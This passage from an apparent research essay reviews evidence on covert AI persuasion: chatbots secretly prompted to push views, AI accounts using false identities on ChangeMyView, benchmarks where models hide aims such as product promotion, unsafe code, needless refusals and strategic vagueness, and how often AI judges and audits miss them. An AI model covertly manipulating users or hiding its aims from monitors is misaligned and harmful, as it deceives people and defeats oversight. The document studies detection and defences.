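The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than people using the ordinary version did. Both differences were about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale. The covert group was also slightly less willing to recommend the chatbot to a friend or keep using it, by 0.11 SD each. They trusted it about as much as the other participants did and sent about as many messages.

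The message counts are a poor guide to how ordinary customers would behave, because the researchers paid people to keep talking. The ratings are more informative. Measured in standard deviations, people's willingness to keep using the chatbot fell about three times as much as their views on UBI shifted. A company would probably accept that tradeoff only if it cared a great deal about UBI.

Ordinary users might notice less, however. Velez and colleagues told participants at sign-up that they might see persuasive material, and the weekly surveys kept asking about UBI. Someone who answers a question about UBI on Monday and then hears about it from a chatbot on Wednesday has a clue that most users would lack.

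Arguing harder would probably have lost more goodwill. The researchers took 437 messages that the covert version had answered with a mention of UBI, and generated a new reply to each using the instruction for open persuasion. A program that predicts which answers users will like scored the covert reply higher in 67% of cases.

### How far the result reaches

The experiment made covert persuasion easier than it normally is. The researchers picked an issue on which opinions should move easily, paid people to have conversations and added prompts about the economy. They would expect an even smaller effect on an issue that divides the parties.

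Other features of the study made influence harder. The researchers deliberately kept the instruction restrained and changed only the system prompt, whereas a company could also train its model to be more persuasive or steer it towards one-sided sources. Participants had used the chatbot for only four weeks when the persuasion began, while some people have used theirs for years.

The experiment also tested a hidden aim rather than indirect wording. When the chatbot brought up UBI, it argued openly for or against it without disclosing that someone had told it to. Nobody asked it to use loaded words, metaphors or vague promises, and the experiment did not compare different ways of making the same point.

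Sustained framing could partly make up for the shortage of openings to bring up UBI. Whenever unemployment or existing benefits came up, a model could describe unemployment as something that happens *to* people and benefits as a maze. This could make UBI more attractive without naming it. Whether eight weeks of such answers would change anyone's opinion is unknown, and the small average effects of metaphor are a reason to doubt that they would change it much.

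### The missing effects

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects of AI persuasion in the US midterm elections and in foreign influence operations, and found almost nothing. We might expect to see effects outside experiments by now if AI is as persuasive as it seemed when Hackenburg and colleagues matched it against expert debaters.

Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. About 90% of this was Republican money, and the Republicans lost badly. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but in key races the polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points. One campaign used chatbots to canvass voters by text message. Only 1.7% of the people it contacted replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, or about two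 or three people for every thousand contacted.

Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have already agreed to give the model their attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise considers persuasiveness the easy part and getting people's attention the hard part. He cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Even if AI makes the arguments almost free, a campaign still has to pay to put them in front of voters. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, similarly found that the large effects predicted for the 2024 election year did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered far more.

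These arguments are strong against the idea that AI is already swinging elections by large margins, but much weaker against small effects. Polls can be wrong by four points for many reasons, and an error of that size could easily hide a one-point shift in either direction. An AI-generated advertisement also differs from a chatbot that someone has chosen to consult. And the foreign operations and secret instructions we know about may be the clumsy ones.

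The argument about attention also applies less to the companies that run popular chatbots, because they already have an audience, while a campaign has to find one. But they still lack an audience that wants to discuss the relevant subject, as the eight-week experiment found.

Covert AI persuasion has worked outside the laboratory among people who wanted to discuss their views. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, describes an experiment in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on Reddit's ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts changed minds more successfully than about 98% of human users. They also used false identities, including a rape victim and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The result is more realistic in one way, because users did not know they were in an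 experiment, but few places on the internet have so many people asking to have their minds changed. Linch still concludes that real-world effects seem smaller than the experimental results suggest.

### Close votes and growing reliance

Velez and colleagues accept that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election. The chatbot in their experiment argued against each person's existing view, and its effect on support was about one percentage point. Suppose 100,000 people vote on the traffic charge, 40,000 of them use the same chatbot, and half of those users oppose the charge. A company that wanted the charge to pass could gain votes only from people who did not already support it. If one in a hundred of those 20,000 opponents switched sides, 200 votes would move from no to yes. The gap would change by 400 votes, which would alter the result only if the charge would otherwise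 have lost by fewer than 400.

That would decide only a vote closer than about 50.2% to 49.8%. The one-point estimate is also very uncertain, with a plausible range from −1.6 to 3.7. But a company that serves many cities would sometimes encounter a vote that close, and the figure leaves out any further spread through what users write to one another. The researchers compare their main result to the effect of campaign advertisements on how much voters like a candidate, which is also small, although campaigns still pay for advertisements.

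People increasingly turn to chatbots when they have to decide how to vote. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of US conversations with Claude on Election Day touched on politics, and more than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the share in late September. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Democratic voter in Los Angeles who asked Claude how to help keep a Republican out of the top two in the mayoral primary. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over a member of the city council. Nothing suggests that this advice served a hidden aim, but a covert instruction could have changed the advice and perhaps her vote.

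Even half a percent of conversations involves many people when a chatbot has many millions of users. Free Systems compares this to the argument over Facebook, whose executives often pointed out that politics made up only about 6% of what users saw. Many people still thought that a platform that large could shape elections through a small part of its activity.

Velez and colleagues argue that the people who bring up politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and their opinions are usually the hardest to change. That seems right for a contest between two well-known parties, but it is less convincing for judicial races and ballot measures, where Anthropic found that users were much more likely to want help weighing their options or deciding. Even someone who follows national politics closely may know nothing about the candidates for a county court.

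A local vote on a traffic charge would be such a contest. A resident who asks a chatbot about it the night before has raised the subject herself, may have no firm view, and will vote before the effect can fade much. The closest evidence for her situation is the social media test, whose effect was about five times that of eight weeks of passing mentions.

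## Can a hidden aim be recognised in a single text?

A resident who distrusts the chatbot's answer about the traffic charge could show it to a linguist. To conclude that somebody had secretly told the chatbot to favour the charge, the linguist would have to find wording that favours it and then establish why that wording is there. Most research has tested only whether people or programs can find such wording, which is itself difficult.

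### Marking biased words

Wikipedia asks editors to write from a neutral point of view, and its public edit history shows which words they removed as biased. Marta Recasens, Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Dan Jurafsky studied these edits in *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language* (2013) and found two main kinds of bias. In framing bias, the choice of word favours one side, as when an article called large new houses "McMansions" and an editor changed it to "homes". In epistemological bias, the wording makes a claim look more or less certain than it is. For example, saying that research "revealed" an effect implies that the effect is real, while "indicated" leaves room for doubt.

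The researchers then showed people sentences in which an editor had changed one biased word, and asked them to identify it. People chose the correct word only about 37% of the time, and a program trained on the edits did so about 34% of the time. In one respect the task was easier than checking a council notice, because every sentence contained a word that somebody had objected to. But the correct answer was based on one editor's opinion, and a reader who chose a different word may have had a good reason.

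Other researchers label whole phrases with techniques from a fixed list. Giovanni Da San Martino and colleagues had professional annotators mark the exact words in news articles that used one of 18 propaganda techniques, such as loaded language, name-calling or an appeal to fear. Two annotators worked separately, then settled their differences with a third person. A shortened list was used in a 2020 contest at SemEval, a series of workshops where research teams test their programs on the same data. The organisers merged some rare techniques and dropped intentional vagueness because the annotators had found so few examples.

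Contests like this usually report an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a system finds most of the real cases and most of its flags are right. The best system in 2020 scored about 0.52 for finding the spans, and the best at naming the technique in an already marked span scored about 0.62. Systems did best on loaded language, which is common and often shows in a single word. They tended to do worst on rare techniques that depend on the whole argument, such as the straw man, which misrepresents an opponent's position. In *IHPP*, a collection of strongly partisan Italian news, Maggini, Bassi and colleagues (2026) also found that loaded language was the trait that best set partisan paragraphs apart.

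In the 2023 SemEval contest, annotators labelled articles in nine languages for 23 persuasion techniques, including vagueness. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement was about 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.67. The best system for English scored only about 0.38. A program can hardly learn to apply labels consistently if trained people don't. The disagreement may also come from the subject itself, since two fair-minded residents could differ over whether "relief" is loaded.

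Da San Martino's list also left out card stacking, another name for selective emphasis, because annotators could not judge it without information from outside the article. For example, an annotator can underline the word "relief" but cannot mark the £1,400 that the text leaves out.

### Recovering what a text implies

Linguists in Italy have collected about 1,400 speeches by 150 politicians, from 1946 to 2023, and marked the passages that indirectly convey something doubtful. Three annotators worked on each speech, and an expert then wrote a final explanation of every marked passage. For example, one speaker said that the last thing Italy needed was "another government that is a slave to the banks", which implies that Mario Monti's government, then in power, was one.

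In *They want to pretend not to understand*, Paci, Panunzi and Pezzelle (2025) tested whether language models could work out these hidden meanings. Given four possible explanations, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, chose the right one 70% of the time. The researchers estimated that the best achievable score was about 91%. Choosing whichever explanation shared the most words with the passage would have scored 64%, and the other three models did worse than that. When GPT-4o-mini had to write its own explanations, linguists judged 21% to 27% of them fully correct, depending on the prompt, and at least a third completely wrong.

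Larger models do better on multiple choice. *Evaluating the abilities of LLMs and SpeechLMs in discovering implicit contents* (Gregori, Paci and Panunzi, 2026) used a version of the speeches that included recordings. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored 86% from the transcripts alone. Models that also received the audio did worse.

Training helps with some devices much more than others. In *Teaching LLMs to unveil tendentious implicit contents of Italian political communication* (Paci, Gregori and Panunzi, 2026), two small models learned from 25,000 of the experts' explanations. They then explained 73% and 77% of presuppositions correctly, but only 17% and 29% of implicatures. The test used only 50 passages for each model, but the gap is large and makes sense, because a presupposition usually has a trigger in the sentence and an implicature often does not. When one politician warned vaguely against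 an "improvised" majority, a model named a party he had not mentioned.

In these tests, someone had already marked the passage and the prompt said that it implied something, which helped the models a lot. *IMPOLS at EVALITA 2026* (Gregori, Paci and Saccone, 2026) reports a contest closer to real detection, in which systems had to decide whether a marked passage contained doubtful implied content. The best trained system scored 0.95, compared with 0.46 for a small model that had only a short prompt. This comparison overstates the benefit of training, because the prompt asked whether the passage contained an implicit meaning that was "not bona fide true", jargon that would confuse most people. About half the passages contained doubtful implied content, a far higher share than in ordinary text.

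Describing the device to a model can help the model recognise it, though not reliably. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025), one small model's score rose from 56% to 68% on remarks that break one of Grice's maxims when the maxims were explained to it, but another model stayed at about 51%. Lachenmaier et al. (2025) found that models also often struggled to reject false presuppositions in loaded political questions they were asked. A model that accepts "the daily gridlock" when a user mentions it may also be poor at flagging the phrase in a notice.

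### Finding metaphors

Models are fairly good at finding metaphors. In *Metaphor Identification Using Large Language Models*, Fuoli, Huang and colleagues (2025) had ten models tag every metaphor in film reviews where people had already marked the metaphors. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.73 with a simple instruction, and a smaller model that the researchers had trained on most of the reviews scored 0.79. Many of the disagreements between models and people were over cases where specialists are also unsure what counts as a metaphor.

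High scores on metaphor tests are weaker evidence that a model understands metaphors than they seem. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025) asked models what followed from a metaphorical sentence, then replaced the metaphors with literal paraphrases and asked again. Most of the models did slightly worse on the paraphrases, which should have been easier if metaphors were the difficult part. They conclude that sentence length and the number of shared words affected the scores more than metaphor did.

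The bigger problem for finding hidden aims is that metaphors are so common. The film reviews contained 2,599 metaphorical expressions in about 59,000 words, or one every 23 words, though nobody suspects the reviewers of hiding an aim. A perfect metaphor detector would flag "choking" in the council's notice, but it would also flag something in nearly every other text the resident read that day.

### When a model tries to be subtle

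Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, asked whether persuasion is harder to spot when AI has written it. They built a benchmark, Persuaficial, from news articles, diplomats' social media posts and arguments on Reddit's ChangeMyView. Four models rewrote 500 persuasive English texts from each source in different ways, then tried to tell persuasive texts from unpersuasive ones. The researchers repeated this with news in five other languages.

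| How the AI produced the text | Average change in detection score, compared with human persuasion |
|---|---|
| Paraphrased it | 0.7% lower |
| Made the persuasion stronger | 5.3% higher |
| Wrote freely from a one-sentence summary | 9.8% higher |
| Made the persuasion subtler | 20.4% lower |

AI persuasion is therefore harder to detect when the model is instructed to be subtle than when it writes freely. This held in all six languages. On English news articles, GPT-4.1 Mini's score fell from 0.74 for the human texts to 0.40 for the subtle rewrites.

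Half the texts in each test were persuasive, so a program that flagged every text would score 0.67. None of the four detectors beat that score on the ChangeMyView arguments, even on those written by humans, perhaps because nearly everyone on that forum is trying to persuade someone. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.65 on subtle news articles, which is no better than flagging everything.

The subtle rewrites may also no longer have been persuasive, in which case a detector would be right to pass them. Trained annotators checked 400 of the AI texts and found that nearly all met the criteria for persuasion, but they were looking for it, and the researchers didn't test whether the texts changed anyone's mind. The subtle versions used "might" more often and replaced some exclamations and rhetorical questions with plain statements. Careful scientists write in much the same way, so a detector that treated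 these features as signs of persuasion would flag a lot of honest work.

### Ten hidden intentions

The Persuaficial detectors were meant to detect any persuasion, covert or open. *Unknown Unknowns*, by Devansh Srivastav, David Pape and Lea Schönherr, tests whether covert patterns in particular can be detected. The researchers instructed two small models to behave in one of ten covert ways whenever a particular topic came up, and normally otherwise. For instance, a model might promote Mercedes whenever someone asked about cars. They collected 400 answers for each of the ten categories, about half without the covert behaviour, and repeated each behaviour on a second topic to see whether detectors had learned the behaviour or only the topic.

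Three people checked a tenth of the answers without knowing which were clean. Their majority verdict matched the researchers' labels at least 87% of the time in every category. For vagueness it matched in all 40 cases, although individual checkers disagreed fairly often.

The first detectors were simple classifiers that did well on the topic of their training examples but badly on new topics. A classifier trained to detect needless refusals to discuss pizza could miss needless refusals to discuss plants. Classifiers also flagged harmless answers that shared vocabulary with ones that had a hidden aim, such as a factual reply to a question about what right-wing extremists think of immigration.

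The researchers then used language models as judges. In one condition, the prompt described the particular behaviour to look for. In the other, it asked only about manipulation in general. GPT-5.4, the newest judge, missed 18% of the covert answers when told what to look for and 27% when not told. Those averages hide enormous differences:

| Hidden intention | Behaviour on the main topic | Missed when told | Missed when not told | Clean answers flagged when not told |
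|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic vagueness | Evades questions about AI | 53% | 99.5% | 0% |
| False authority | Invents credentials on legal questions | 6% | 4% | 9% |
| Excessive caution | Refuses questions about pizza | 3% | 26% | 16% |
| Simulated consensus | Invents agreement about fasting | 0% | 7% | 1% |
| Unsafe code | Adds weaknesses to Python programs | 3% | 58% | 12% |
| Commercial manipulation | Promotes Mercedes | 51% | 14% | 27% |
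| Political manipulation | Promotes far-right views on immigration | 4% | 4% | 10% |
| Selective personalisation | Echoes the user's views on electric cars | 45% | 41% | 13% |
| Emotional manipulation | Makes people feel guilty about food | 6% | 10% | 13% |
| Disinformation | Makes false claims about China | 8% | 6% | 2% |

The seemingly reassuring result for political manipulation comes from text in which the model promoted extremist views, from the far right on immigration and from the far left on equality. It is therefore little evidence of whether GPT-5.4 would notice that a summary of the traffic charge was slightly too favourable.

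Vagueness is closer to the wording a council might use, and GPT-5.4 missed almost every case of it when given no description. It still missed 97% when the researchers gave it all ten definitions at once. Developers train chatbots to hedge, so a model may treat evasive answers as normal. In its written reasoning, another judge, QwQ-32B, often justified treating manipulative answers as harmless.

A judge can catch vagueness if it flags answers readily enough. Without a description, Claude Opus 4 caught 88% of the vague answers, but it also flagged 29% of the clean ones in that category and 66% of clean answers overall. OpenAI's o3 flagged only 3% of clean answers but missed 52% of the covert ones. GPT-5.4 was not clearly better than the older GPT-4.1, which missed 12% with a description and 20% without one.

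The researchers describe their test as a best case for detection, because the behaviour was overt and each answer stood alone. But the scoring was harsh in one way, because each answer had only one official label. A judge without a description could lose marks for pointing out a different manipulation that was really there. That could explain some of the false alarms, but not the failure to spot vagueness.

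### Spotting an undisclosed advertisement

Oddly, both GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 missed far more commercial cases when told what to look for. GPT-4.1 missed 32% when told and 4% with the general prompt. The general prompt made both models more likely to flag any answer in this category, including clean ones. A judge given a definition of covert promotion may also reasonably not count recommending a Mercedes to someone who wants a car. The promotion is obvious only to someone who has seen the model recommend the same make to everyone.

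Sebastian Schmidt and colleagues had more success in *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* (2024). They had language models insert advertisements into answers to search queries, then trained small programs to find them. These programs caught more than 90% of the advertisements, and more than 90% of what they flagged was advertising, whereas general-purpose language models did poorly. This suggests that a browser could one day block such advertisements, if real ones resemble those in the training data.

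But an inserted advertisement adds text that a program can be trained to detect. A program trained to find praise for a product would find little in the caveats that Salvi and colleagues' covert bookseller attached to rival books.

### What a flag is worth

Even a good judge can be wrong about most of the texts it flags if hidden aims are rare. The share of flags that are right is the judge's precision, which depends on prevalence, the share of all the texts that carry a hidden aim:

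precision = (share caught × prevalence) ÷ [(share caught × prevalence) + (share of clean texts flagged × (1 − prevalence))]

When GPT-4.1 was told what to look for, it flagged 88% of covert answers and 10% of clean ones. If half of all texts have a hidden aim, its precision (the share of flagged texts that have one) is 0.44 ÷ (0.44 + 0.05), or about 90%. If one in a hundred does, its precision is 0.0088 ÷ (0.0088 + 0.099), or about 8%. The table gives the same calculation for 10,000 texts.

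| Prevalence | Texts with a hidden aim | Caught | Clean texts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,400 | 500 | 90% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 880 | 900 | 49% |
| 1% | 100 | 88 | 990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 10 | about 9 | 999 | 0.9% |

The judge is equally good in every row. But when only 1% of texts have a hidden aim, it examines so many clean texts that it wrongly flags 11 of them for every text it flags correctly.

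Nobody knows the real prevalence, but it can be low even for a secretly instructed model. In the eight-week experiment, the covert chatbot brought up universal basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. Even if an investigator had singled out that chatbot and run this judge on its conversations, fewer than a quarter of the flags would have been correct.

If 1% of texts have a hidden aim, a judge that catches 88% of them can flag at most about 0.9% of clean texts for half its flags to be right, and only about 0.1% for nine out of ten to be right. The test set is too small to show that any judge has a false-alarm rate that low. GPT-4.1 made no mistakes on simulated consensus when told to look for it, but with only 200 clean answers in that category, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, only about 40% of its flags would be right at 1% prevalence, even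 if it caught every case.

The average also makes some categories look worse than they are. When told to look for political manipulation, GPT-5.4 flagged only about 0.6% of clean answers. If 1% of all answers were manipulative, about 63% of its flags would be correct. This result again applies to open extremism.

A flag with 8% precision is still useful. Someone looking for the 100 covert texts among 10,000 could read only the 1,078 that the judge flagged and expect to find 88 of the covert ones, if she could recognise them herself. But accusing a council officer because of one flag would be unfair. If a former employee had already revealed that the camera firm slanted about half its drafts, the same flag on one of the firm's drafts would be right 90% of the time, though most of the evidence would have come from the employee.

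### From a device to an aim

In the hidden-intentions test, an answer counted as covert because the researchers had instructed the model to behave that way. An ordinary model might recommend a Mercedes in exactly the same words, and no human or AI judge could tell the two answers apart by reading them. Some of the missed cases may therefore have contained no sign of a hidden aim in the text.

The same difficulty affects the examples the researchers collected from public models to show that all ten intentions occur in practice. When asked whether capital punishment deters crime, a small Qwen model replied that some studies find an effect and others do not. The researchers counted this as strategic vagueness, but it may be a fair summary of divided research. Another model wrote "As a licensed pharmacist", but the user had just addressed it as one. A third called one make of car "Cheapskate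 Chevrolet" after a user asked for something cheap, which looks more like an error by a very small model than an attempt to promote the rival make. All three answers could mislead someone, but they are weak evidence of a covert goal.

Linguists who annotate political speeches face a milder form of this problem. Garassino and colleagues classify the presupposition that Italians are not free as potentially manipulative because they consider it a slogan, but a speaker who sincerely believes it may not be trying to keep listeners from questioning it. Leaving out a premise is just as ambiguous. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of arguments with an unstated premise, notes that people often leave a premise out only to avoid stating the obvious. A propagandist, however, can omit one because readers would reject it if they examined it.

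A device is evidence of a hidden aim only to the extent that it appears more often when there is such an aim. Suppose 60% of the drafts from the camera firm's slanted software call the charge a "relief", but so do 30% of the drafts that officers write unaided. The word is twice as likely in a slanted draft, so finding it in a notice doubles the odds that the notice came from the software. A reader who had put the chance at 1% should now put it at about 2%. Several such words would be stronger evidence, but not as strong as multiplying their effects would suggest, because an officer who likes the charge will probably use them together.

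## Would audits, warnings or legal bans stop it?

One notice that calls the charge a "relief" proves little, but a tester who collects hundreds of texts from the same software can find out whether it favors one side. Because she is judging the software rather than a single text, the rarity of hidden aims matters much less. Researchers and regulators have also proposed warning users and banning the practice, either by law or in the rules developers write for their models.

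### Finding a lean across many texts

The tester could ask the camera firm's software for a letter supporting the traffic charge and then for a letter opposing it. A judge who doesn't know what she suspects picks the better-argued letter. She can learn very little from one pair because a model's answers vary each time, so she collects 200 pairs. If the software treats both sides alike and their arguments are equally good, each side should win about 100 times. If the supporting letter wins 120 times, she has evidence of a difference, because chance would produce a gap at least that large less than one time in 100. With only 20 pairs, chance would produce a gap at least as large as 12 to 8 about half the time, even though the proportions are the same.

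She can also run the same test again three months later. If the supporting letter won 100 times in March and 120 times in June, a change that large would happen by chance about one time in 20. This is weaker evidence than the 120 alone because both counts vary, so it takes more pairs to show that a firm has changed its software than to show that the software leans.

Pairs also help testers detect selective emphasis. The opposing letter will probably mention the £1,400 a year that daily drivers would pay. The tester can then ask for a balanced summary and check whether it omits that figure.

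But a lopsided score may have a cause other than bias. If the case for the charge is stronger, even an unbiased model's supporting letters should win more often. The tester can compare the software with other models, although they may all share a bias.

### The developers' own tests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. A model would score badly if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, two Claude models 95% and 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

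The comparison slightly favoured Claude. Anthropic gave its own models a system prompt instructing them to be even-handed, but gave GPT-5 and Gemini no system prompt. A Claude model also graded the answers. When GPT-5 graded a sample of the same answers, it agreed with Claude about even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

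Anthropic's latest models score higher. The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site, reports in *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) that three Claude 5.5 models scored 99% in October 2026, but it found no published number of pairs, grader or margin of error for that run. The site tried 36 pairs of its own on two of the models, and a judge from another company found 34 to 36 of them even-handed. That result is reassuring but imprecise, because even a perfect 36 would be compatible with a model that treats the sides unequally in 8% of pairs.

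OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. Another model scored each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). It checked whether the answer dismissed the user's view, amplified it, stated political opinions as the answering model's own, covered one side more fully, or refused without good reason. In an example that The Decoder describes, an answer that openly agreed with a criticism scored 0.67 and one that set out several perspectives scored 0.

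GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models, whose worst average was 0.138. Charged questions, especially liberal ones, produced more bias than neutral questions, which produced little. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed any sign of political bias.

That last figure makes the problem look smaller than it is, because most answers have nothing to do with politics. If ChatGPT's users resembled Claude's, only about half a percent of conversations would concern elections or voting, and 0.01% of all answers could amount to one in 50 answers on those subjects. OpenAI also left out web search, where the choice of sources can slant an answer.

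A model used as the grader may also introduce a slant. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning, and that they correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. Labelling news is a different task from comparing two answers, but the result is a reason to have people check a sample of the grades.

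Neither company's test would reveal much about the camera firm. Anthropic tested the consumer version of Claude, but businesses that use its developer interface can configure the model to reflect their own values. A model could score 99% on national politics and still have an instruction about traffic charges. The tests also mostly cover arguing, explaining and answering questions. A model could do those things fairly and still shift people's opinions when it polishes their letters, as Tsirtsis and colleagues found.

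### What outsiders found

Readers see more slant in AI answers than the developers do. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes a study in which 10,007 Americans compared anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as biased towards Democratic views, OpenAI's most and Google's least. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that nearly all the models' answers seemed left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Asking the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, particularly among Republicans. But readers can see slant in an accurate answer they dislike, so perceived slant does not prove that an answer is unfair.

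In Sweden, researchers had six models carry out 77 writing tasks on 107 political issues before the 2026 election, producing about 148,000 texts. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that the models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics and that OpenAI's was mostly neutral. Grok differed markedly on migration, crime and gender.

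OpenAI's models look much less neutral when a tester forces them to choose. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that in the October test on the US midterms, OpenAI's model picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts. In the same test, Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts.

These results don't necessarily conflict. The researchers used different versions of the models in different countries, and a model that writes balanced essays may still have a consistent preference when it has to name somebody. An auditor who wants to know how software handles notices about traffic charges should therefore test it by requesting such notices.

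### Who or what caused the slant?

Once auditors have ruled out chance, they still have to find the cause. In *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, Camargo (2026) calls this the inference attribution problem ("inference" is the stage when a trained model produces text). Users see only the final output, which depends on the model's training, its hidden instructions, the documents it retrieves and the software that selects each word.

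Suppose an ordinary model would call the charge a "relief" in 30% of its drafts, and the firm wants 60%. It could fine-tune the model. Or it could leave the model alone and add software that multiplies the weight of "relief" by 3.5 whenever the model is about to choose between that word and a plainer one:

new share = (0.30 × 3.5) ÷ (0.30 × 3.5 + 0.70) = 0.60

If the two systems otherwise behave identically, the tester cannot work out which one she is testing, however many drafts she reads. Camargo proves this for any pattern of output, provided the original model could already have produced every word in it.

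| Cause of the slant | Does it change the trained model? | What an outsider might find |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Yes | No instruction to find |
| System prompt | No | The instruction, if somebody leaks or extracts it |
| Retrieved documents | No | One-sided sources |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity | No | No instruction to find |
| Adjusting the probability of words | No | No instruction to find |

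Companies already adjust word probabilities for harmless reasons, such as adding a statistical watermark that identifies AI text. Camargo offers no evidence that any major company adjusts them to promote a political or commercial aim.

The proof covers only testers who see nothing but the output. With more access, they can change one part of the system at a time. Because xAI publishes the prompt behind X's "Explain this post" button, Tsirtsis and colleagues could remove its guidelines one by one and trace a slant to a single line. Seeing the search results also helps. In the midterm test, Grok's results included posts on X in 41% of answers and a Christian conservative voter guide in 39%, and these sources are probably part of the reason for its choices. But the tester still doesn't know why the search returned them.

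Camargo suggests that operators could run models on secure hardware that issues a signed record of the exact model, instructions and word-selection software in use. Auditors could then tell whether a firm had changed anything after passing a test. Somebody would still have to read the instructions and judge whether they were fair, because the record would prove only which ones ran.

If one of two writing assistants favours one side of an issue, a council choosing between them can buy the other and may not need to know the cause. The cause matters when someone wants to accuse the firm of concealed influence, because concealed influence requires an aim.

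### Warnings that halve the effect

Users can be warned about a slant even if no one knows who caused it. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short general warning on 3,208 Americans in two experiments. The warning said that language models can sound confident without being balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. Participants then had at least three exchanges with a model instructed to change their view. The control group saw no warning.

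In the first experiment, people discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In the second, they discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and a third group saw a specific warning as well. The warning told them which side the model would argue, for example that the model had instructions to make them agree that the country needs more emphasis on traditional family ties.

Across both experiments, opinions in the control group shifted 8.4 points towards the model's side on a 100-point scale, although the plausible range was wide (0.5 to 16.3). Warnings reduced the shift by 48% (plausible range 37% to 60%). The specific warning did no better than the general one. In the second experiment, the two warnings reduced the shift by 3.5 and 3.2 points.

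The real protection may be greater than 48%. The model usually argued against what people already thought, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the next time, even if nobody tries to persuade them. Some of the 8.4 points probably came from this, and a warning could not have prevented that part. But people who have just read about manipulation may not want to admit that a chatbot changed their minds. The first experiment partly guards against this, because one of its five measures asked participants to choose which of two organisations should receive a $100 donation.

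The general warning's success matters because people can issue it without knowing the hidden aim. A school or consumer group could warn residents about chatbots without having heard of the camera firm.

### Why warnings failed elsewhere

Researchers found that a biased writing assistant shifted people's attitudes just as much with a warning as without one. One likely reason is that writers who accept a suggestion make it part of their own text, which makes it harder to discount than an argument from a chatbot they distrust.

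Orchinik and Rand's participants also knew what they were discussing and could watch for one-sided claims about it, whereas someone using a writing assistant is concentrating on her letter. Political subjects may make people more defensive than shopping or investing, where disclosing the seller's interest also did little.

The writing experiments may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit from warnings. Writing assistants have shifted opinions by about 0.2 SD, so a warning that halved the shift would make a difference of 0.1 SD. Researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that with a simple comparison. The two experiments with warnings had 2,582 participants in total, divided among several groups.

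Warnings can also make people resist accurate information. In the experiment where ChatGPT corrected economic misconceptions, Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison found that telling people it was biased against their own party reduced its persuasive effect by 28% and made them argue back more. This resistance helped them keep a false belief. A company's rivals could use such warnings to discredit an honest chatbot.

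Orchinik and Rand found that their warning did not significantly reduce general trust in AI. The estimated fall was 0.8 points out of 100, with a plausible range from a fall of 2.4 to a rise of 0.7. This is encouraging, but every model in their experiments was instructed to persuade. They did not test whether warned people also learn less from a chatbot meant to be fair, or whether the warning still works after people have seen it many times.

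### What Article 5 bans

The European Union's AI Act has the law that comes closest to a ban on concealed influence by AI. Article 5(1)(a) applies when all of these conditions hold:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques that people are not conscious of, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
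4. As a result, they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
5. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

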